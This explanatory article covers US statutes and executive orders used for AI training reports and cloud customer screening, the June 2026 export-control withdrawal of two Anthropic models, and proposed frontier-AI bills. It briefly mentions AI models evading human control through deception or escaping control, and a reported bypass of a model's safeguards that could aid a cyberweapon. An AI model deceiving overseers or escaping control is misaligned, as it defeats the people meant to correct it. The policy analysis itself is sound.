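# Calls for Congress to replace emergency powers as the legal basis for AI training reports and cloud customer screening

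## The emergency powers behind the reporting and cloud screening rules

From 2023 to 2025 the US government tried to set up two systems to track the most powerful artificial intelligence. Under one, companies that train very large AI models would report their plans, security measures and safety tests to the Commerce Department. Under the other, cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, would verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who train large models on rented machines. Congress had passed no law on either subject, so the government relied on two older statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign element during a declared national emergency. Safety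 advocates, lawyers and legislators have since called on Congress to pass a law specifically authorizing such rules.

### Statutes, orders and rules

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It lasts until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires under a sunset clause, which sets an end date.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and a later president can revoke it at any time without a vote in Congress.

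An agency rule is a level lower. An agency writes it under a power granted by a statute, and once final it binds companies directly. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues the final text. To repeal a final rule, it normally has to repeat those steps, though Congress or a court can also end the rule. A proposal binds nobody. The law firm Steptoe told its clients in *Commerce proposes significant new regulations on AI training and IaaS providers* that the cloud proposal imposed no immediate duties and that a final rule would have to follow. An agency can also withdraw a proposal or leave it unfinished.

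In both systems, a proposed rule depended on one or more executive orders, which depended on a statute. When a statute lapses or a president revokes an order, anything that depends on it loses its legal basis.

### Training reports and the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. Title I lets the president give government contracts priority over other orders, and Title III lets the president fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, the provision relevant to AI reports.

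Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as necessary or appropriate to carry out the DPA. The government may demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. This authority expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which the DPA defines broadly to include energy production, homeland security and space. Section 705 does not require a declared emergency, although critics class the DPA with the emergency powers.

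Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, gave this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls and industry surveys. BIS mostly uses section 705 to survey single industries. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing in defense production. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994 and that its past surveys described an industry at a single point in time.

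Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used section 705 more continuously. In section 4.2(a), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, useful across many contexts, and with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and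 total computing power. People have since disputed whether section 705 reaches this far.

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent. BIS argued that the reports served the DPA's purpose because makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software already use AI. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies can build the leading models, whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defense products, and what an adversary might do with them.

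Two thresholds decided who had to report:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, that is, basic arithmetic steps, with a multiplication and the addition that follows it counting as two;
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines connect to one another over data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The networking condition distinguishes a cluster that can work on one model as a single machine from a building of loosely connected computers. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

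A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the cluster threshold, would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold. No real training run achieves that maximum, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% use, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would need about 290 days at 40% use, so a developer willing to train for that long could have to report a model without having to report the cluster.

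BIS proposed quarterly notices, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each would cover the company's plans for the following six months. Covering future plans is useful because a company with the cluster in the example could start and finish a reportable run between two due dates.

The notice itself was only a short email. BIS would answer it with questions, and the company would have 30 days to reply, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report still had to confirm that fact for seven quarters before it could stop. The questions had to address:

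- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owns and holds the model's weights (its finished parameters, which amount to the model itself) and how the company guards them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model fail or do harm, and what the company did about them;
- other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security.

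BIS would keep the answers confidential under section 705(d). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The reporting duty covered every US citizen, permanent resident and organization, including foreign branches, and anyone in the country, but in 2024 all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold.

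### Cloud customers and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The cloud chain starts from IEEPA and is a few years older. To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in large part from abroad. President Barack Obama did so on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over cyberattacks by people outside the United States. Under the National Emergencies Act, such an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the 90 days before, the president gives notice that it will continue. President Donald Trump restated this condition in a message to Congress in the Congressional Record (2026).

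On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump used the 2015 emergency as the basis for Executive Order 13984. In it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of their foreign customers. These providers rent out servers on which customers run their own software and store their own data. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might keep no record of a customer's identity. Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to get around identity verification.

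Biden added AI to this chain in sections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d) of Order 14110. BIS then combined the two presidents' instructions in one proposed rule, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29.

The customer screening rules came from Trump's Order 13984. Each provider would run a written Customer Identification Program, as the law firm Nixon Peabody explained in *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). The order called for minimum standards on the documents and procedures for checking a foreign customer's identity when an account opens and while it stays open, on the records a provider must keep, and on who else may see them. The Secretary could exempt a provider that showed it followed good security practices against abuse. The Secretary could also impose "special measures" by ordering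 providers to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for persons in a foreign country from which a significant number of people used or resold American servers for attacks.

Biden's order created the reporting requirement for AI training. A cloud provider would have to tell Commerce about any transaction it knew of that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would give at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. The Secretary would set and update the technical conditions that put a model in this class. Providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same reports about its own customers, and make sure that resellers verified customers' identities.

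These requirements would have added to the export control and sanctions duties that cloud companies already had, as Arnold & Porter, another law firm, noted in *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Because the emergency concerned threats from abroad, the screening would have applied only to foreign customers. An American company renting the same machines for the same training run would have had to report under the DPA instead.

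### What remains of the two chains

BIS had not finished either rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. In February 2026, an online tracker of the Federal Register still listed no final rule for the cloud proposal, and no final version of the training-report rule is known either.

BIS can still survey AI companies for as long as the DPA is in force, because Section 705 and the 2012 delegation to Commerce do not depend on Order 14110. But since that order was revoked, nothing directs BIS to collect training reports every quarter.

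The DPA itself has become precarious. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, usually without a gap, although it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991. The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and the Act lapsed again for six weeks, until Trump signed a funding law on November 12 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). That law extended the DPA only to January 30, 2026. The annual defense bill of December 2025 then extended it to September 30, 2026, and another stopgap extended it to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The House cleared that stopgap by 370 votes to 48, and it became law the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

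In early December 2026, the DPA is still in force but will expire within days unless Congress acts again. Four of its provisions are exempt from the sunset clause, but section 705 is not one of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to advance the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031, but the bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

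More of the legal basis for the cloud rules remains in force. On March 24, 2026, Trump extended the 2015 cyber emergency for another year beyond April 1. The White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under that emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. Commerce could therefore still finish the rules on identity checks and special measures under the same authority it had in 2024. The reports on foreign training runs and the duties for resellers rested on Order 14110, so they would need a new order or some other legal basis.

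### Export control law as the standing alternative

BIS also administers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which needs neither a declared emergency nor periodic renewal. ECRA is the legal basis for most US export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Before ECRA, an earlier export statute had lapsed, and for years presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring and extending an emergency under IEEPA, an arrangement much like the one behind the cloud proposal.

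Those rules, the Export Administration Regulations, work through licenses. BIS lists more than 3,000 kinds of items that nobody may send abroad, or to certain countries, without its permission, including advanced AI chips bound for China. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an item can be software or data as well as hardware, and a company can "export" a controlled item by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS can also restrict exports to named foreign companies, whatever the item, and can bar Americans from supporting certain weapons programs or chip production in China.

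The regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use. They govern the movement of technology to foreign places and foreign persons, so they fit cloud customers abroad better than an American company training a model in the United States on its own machines. A BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips deals with those customers abroad.

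## Why critics say Congress must authorize these rules, and the replies

People who want Congress to decide on training reports and customer screening disagree about what it should decide. Some support the rules and want a statute to secure them. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, stated this view most clearly in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It supported the reports and urged Congress to "explicitly authorize them". It also endorsed the quarterly schedule, considered the cost small compared with that of building large models, and accepted computing power as an interim threshold.

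Others object to both the powers and the rules, and for them a vote in Congress would be a chance to reject the reporting requirement. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would deter innovation and put trade secrets at risk. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, made similar points while chairing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), a House Oversight Committee hearing on Biden's order. She called his use of the DPA illegal and warned that the government's files on AI companies could become a target list for foreign hackers.

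The existing powers also have defenders. At the same hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, praised Biden's order for balancing innovation with safeguards. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had earlier described the DPA as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. Both still saw a role for Congress. Connolly quoted earlier witnesses who had welcomed the order but said the executive branch could not do all the necessary work alone, and CSET thought the DPA would work better if Congress updated it.

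### Legal fit

Critics argue that Congress wrote section 705 for occasional surveys, and that the Biden administration used it to create a reporting duty with no end date. Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to "ongoing and indefinite" requirements. The Institute for Law & AI points out that President George H. W. Bush raised a concern about section 705 when Congress renewed the DPA in 1992. He said that using it in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would intrude on business owners and workers.

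Republicans raised the issue within weeks of Biden's order. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained that Biden had invoked the DPA for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department that the DPA lets the government promote production, not regulate new technologies. That June, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the DPA for wartime supply. Raimondo cited other uses of it, such as semiconductors, in an exchange published in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

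Mehra (2025) gives the most detailed legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra argues that the government's demands for information must serve the DPA's purpose of keeping critical goods available for national defense. Presidents used the act for military supplies in the Korean War and ventilators in the pandemic. AI is not in short supply, and Biden justified his order partly by fraud, discrimination and job losses, which have no direct link to defense. Mehra concludes that the reports would mainly have helped the government write future AI regulations.

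Mehra argues that a lawful order would need a concrete "nexus" with defense capabilities, a specific threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. The nexus test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear connection between an order by President Bill Clinton and the purposes of the procurement law he had invoked.

The BIS proposal meets some of these objections. BIS justified it by the military's need for reliable and secure AI, not by discrimination or job losses. Section 705 also authorizes industry studies whether or not there is a shortage. The Institute for Law & AI called two common objections "legally dubious": that the DPA concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. But it found the peacetime use and indefinite duration unusual, and saw executive overreach as a potential problem. The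 duration is so far the critics' strongest legal point, and no court appears to have ruled on it before Trump revoked the order.

A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to let an agency claim a power of great economic or political significance unless a statute clearly grants it. Mehra argues that Biden's order might qualify, citing compliance costs, delayed products and the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024, but gives no cost figure. Even at $300 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected all new respondents to spend would cost only $1.5 million a year. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to a rule requiring companies to have a license to train or release a model.

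On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA, the law behind the cloud proposal, does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed a baseline tariff of 10% on all trading partners and tariffs of up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (2026). The Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA grants, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

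Customer screening resembles the restrictions on foreign transactions that IEEPA expressly allows and is not a tax, so the tariff ruling does not by itself undermine the cloud proposal. The ruling's weight on the major questions doctrine is also uncertain. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein counts the ruling as a use of the doctrine. But only three justices supported a narrower part of the ruling, according to TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* (2026), so the six who voted against the tariffs may not all have endorsed the doctrine.

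### Durability

Rules built on executive orders last only as long as presidents want them. Trump revoked Order 14110 less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The cyber emergency and the DPA also need repeated renewal. A statute would stay in force from one president to the next. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes this argument about AI rules in general and calls for legislation that binds the next administration as well as the current one.

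Opponents of the reports worry instead that the rules will never end. Mace said that if AI is an emergency it is not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Americans for Prosperity argues that Congress meant emergency powers for sudden crises that require swift action. These complaints are compatible with the worry about revocation, because both arise from applying powers designed for temporary use to a technology that is here to stay.

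Defenders of the existing powers reply that Congress is slow. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that substantial AI legislation might be "many months or even years away" and that the government would have to rely on existing powers until then. Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, but only a handful had become law, mostly as research provisions inside larger acts. Advocates were still asking Congress for a framework in the second half of 2026, so the prediction of delay was right.

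But the existing powers did not fill the gap for long. BIS had not finished either rule when the presidency changed hands. That change threatened the rules more than the DPA's possible expiry did, since Congress has nearly always renewed the act and both parties use it. Trump invoked it again on October 22, 2026, to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

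### Reach

IEEPA requires a foreign element, so it cannot authorize screening of purely American customers. Section 705 lets the government collect information, but not impose safety duties. If a report showed that a developer had barely tested a dangerous model, BIS could ask more questions but could not use section 705 to order better tests or delay the release.

The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but acknowledged this limit. It wrote that reports are "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly", because commercial pressure may lead them to release models without enough testing. It wanted required safety measures or clearer legal liability to change those incentives.

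Other parts of the DPA authorize more than surveys. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use such agreements to adopt common safety standards or limit the pace at which training runs grow. Under Title I, the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. The Institute considers this unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law. Using the DPA to control AI development would therefore extend the government's reach, but it would be harder to justify under the statute than surveys are.

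Another reply is that the government can get much of what it needs by asking. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that neither the DPA nor IEEPA could reliably support mandatory vetting of models before release. They propose that developers voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If the tests revealed a serious cyber threat, the government's cybersecurity agency could draw on an existing fund to help public and private organizations prepare. The plan needs no new law, but it depends on developers' consent, which Ball and Frazier call its biggest uncertainty.

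### Accountability

Critics also argue that broad discretion without published criteria invites arbitrary use. The 2024 proposals are a mild example, because BIS published its reporting thresholds and asked for comments, though it had not made public the details of its January survey of companies. The risk is greater when officials use the same statutes to give companies orders.

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms within days.

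Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably thinking of Title I of the DPA, which lets the government compel companies to accept and perform contracts. Biden had used only the information-gathering power in Title VII, but that precedent still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all.

The strength of the Pentagon's case depended on what it demanded. It could argue that the same model without the contractual limits on use was an existing product sold on different terms. Making Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would look more like demanding a new product, which the DPA does not clearly let the government do. Rozenshtein added that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to change a company's behavior. He concluded that Congress should set the rules for military AI.

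Mehra calls the potential for executive overreach "exactly the problem in need of a remedy" but doubts that legislation would solve it. Members of Congress know their expertise in AI is limited, so they would probably delegate broad authority to agencies. Those agencies would depend on the largest AI companies for technical knowledge, and the companies could use that dependence to obtain rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

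### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two AI models through export controls. Those controls rest on ECRA, a standing statute, so the case tests whether the critics' objections apply only to emergency authority.

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to review frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The National Security Agency would assess their hacking abilities using classified criteria. Developers would give the government access 30 days before releasing a covered model to "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that Trump invoked no statute and never defined a trusted partner. He also expressly ruled out using the order to create a mandatory license.

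On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

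*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models shared.

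Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs an export license. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia.

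The legal difficulty is that a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could respond that users can train a rival model on enough of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this would probably not suffice, because BIS does not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct the original source code from it.

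A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order. According to the essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis, partly because Congress barred its use against "informational materials".

The objections about legal fit and accountability returned even under a standing statute. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He defended the restrictions as a national security measure and a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). In mid-October the administration still had not published the framework under Order 14409 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

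### Emergency law or broad delegation

The June episode weakens the claim that emergency law is the main problem and supports a different one, that officials will stretch any broad statute written for another purpose. Commentators with quite different politics reached versions of this conclusion, though they disagree about the remedy.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) criticizes executive control without explicit authority from Congress. It notes that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request two weeks after the order to Anthropic. It also describes a hypothetical danger, in which an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to new models before an election while denying it to the Democrats.

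The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply under any statute the president used, including those for emergency authority and export controls.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) judged the withdrawal in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* by four principles: officials should publish rules, announce them in advance, stay within clear legal authority and treat like cases alike. Anthropic, not the government, had disclosed the order, and hardly anyone had expected it. The legal basis was doubtful, and other companies' models with advanced hacking abilities remained available. Frazier called on Congress to pass a governance framework. At the 2024 hearing, Cato's Jennifer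 Huddleston had criticized Biden's order on separation-of-powers grounds, so support for legislation now includes an institution that had opposed his approach.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a nominally voluntary program had become involuntary licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to obtain approval. A statute would help with this only if it set those requirements or forced an agency to publish them.

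Just Security published two different answers. The essay on the "chokepoint state" blames broad executive discretion, which it traces back well before Trump. It also warns that the leading AI companies may benefit from that discretion because they can help choose the trusted partners and shape the rules, and that making the process mandatory would further entrench their position. The analysis of the Anthropic order focuses more on the gap in the law, arguing that Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use unless the government considers broader safety rules.

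The essay's warning and Mehra's are both arguments against a statute that merely gives Commerce a general power over AI. Such a law would remove the doubts about legal fit and the risk of expiry, but officials could still decide case by case, in private, which companies to restrict. To answer the accountability objection, Congress would have to write the criteria for restricting companies, the disclosure duties and the right to go to court into the statute.

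## Proposed statutes on training reports and frontier model oversight

On April 9, 2024, six months before it endorsed BIS's reporting rule, the Center for AI Policy released a draft statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft went well beyond reports and would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to classify AI systems by risk, issue permits and monitor the hardware used for AI. Developers who broke the rules would face civil and criminal liability, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

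The draft also gave the new agency emergency powers against imminent AI threats. These powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The Center's version had a shorter first deadline than an IEEPA emergency and was specific to AI. But an agency head could start it without the president, and it would cover purely American developers. The Center evidently did not object to emergency powers as such, provided Congress wrote them for AI.

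Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the draft in the libertarian magazine Reason, and Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor. According to Green-Lowe, Chilson had claimed that the bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather models, force all open-source projects to track their users, and allow emergency powers to run for six months. Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted weather models and required regulators to treat open-source projects fairly. He also cited the two-month limit on the emergency powers, but did not say how long they could last once a president had approved them.

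The Center wrote in *Model Legislation* (2024) that it hoped congressional offices would borrow "part or all" of the text. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

A narrower draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025), followed on April 29, 2025. It would exempt narrow AI systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need an independent auditor to confirm that a model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit, could demand more safeguards, and would then issue a permit for deployment. AI data centers would have to meet security standards and verify their customers. The draft kept emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

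A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2024 BIS proposal, would cost roughly $140 million, far below the $1 billion limit for the exemption. This estimate assumes a chip that can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% of that rate and rents for $2 an hour, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. If the exemption applied to each run separately, developers could train models several times larger than the BIS threshold without a permit. If it counted all of a company's training, the largest developers would need permits even when each of their models was fairly cheap.

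### The Romney framework and its successor

A week after the Center's first draft, four senators released a framework for reducing extreme AI risks: Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King. They focused on the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Their framework covered very large general-purpose models, with a proposed threshold of 10^26 operations, and followed a model through three stages:

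- Hardware: companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or uses and vet their customers.
- Development: developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft.
- Deployment: developers would need a license before release, and the terms could range from open publication for low-risk models to vetted customers only for riskier ones.

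The first two stages would have put both of the Biden administration's reporting systems into a single statute. The third would have added a power that neither the DPA's survey provision nor the cloud proposal contained. The senators left open who would run the system, suggesting an interagency committee, an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency.

In December 2024 the senators turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They settled on a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department as the overseer. A single section of the bill covered the oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing, so it still treated training and cloud services as parts of one problem. But they introduced the bill in the last weeks of a Congress, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3,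 2025, the day Romney retired.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had challenged Biden's use of the DPA in 2024, became the lead sponsor of the main House proposals. In June 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue the previous year. A higher tier began at $500 million. The draft included transparency duties, audits by licensed outside organizations and whistleblower protections, as well as long sections on jobs, education and research.

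The following month the sponsors moved the frontier model provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, would write the detailed rules. The bill adds duties as a developer grows:

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new frontier model, due by the time of release; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
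| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | A public plan for managing catastrophic risk, a yearly outside audit, registration, and summaries every three months of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

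An auditor checks each year whether the company follows its own plan, and a verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. The verifier's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

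Verifiers have wide discretion when weighing benefits against risks. To encourage them to be strict, the bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a new violation. The US Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day.

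The FRONTIER Act differs from the 2024 BIS rule in what companies would have to report. BIS had asked for training plans in advance and for reports on large clusters. Under the bill, companies would register their owners, addresses and contacts, and would file model reports only at release. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), contains no duty to report planned training runs or clusters. The government would, however, learn much more about safety incidents and about models that companies use internally, and some of this information would be public. To get early warning of a very large training run, the government would still need section 705 of the DPA or another law.

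The bill responds directly to the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

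These are most of the safeguards that critics of the June order had asked for. The summary also calls section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could get around that limit by saying that a new order, like the June one, rested on export control grounds. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the export control power as well.

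Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reported in late September that neither the earlier draft nor the year's other leading proposals had reached a floor vote.

### Government testing before release

Other bills would have the government itself examine models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to take part before selling a model. The bill went to the Senate Commerce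 Committee.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in July 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and to enter the model in a registry at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The bill's definition of "frontier" has no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Biden's 2023 order used very similar language.

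Under this bill, the NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but it could not veto a release, and the developer could ignore the guidance. A developer that withheld access would face a penalty starting at $100,000 for each day the model was on the market without that guidance. Before suing, the Attorney General would give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over.

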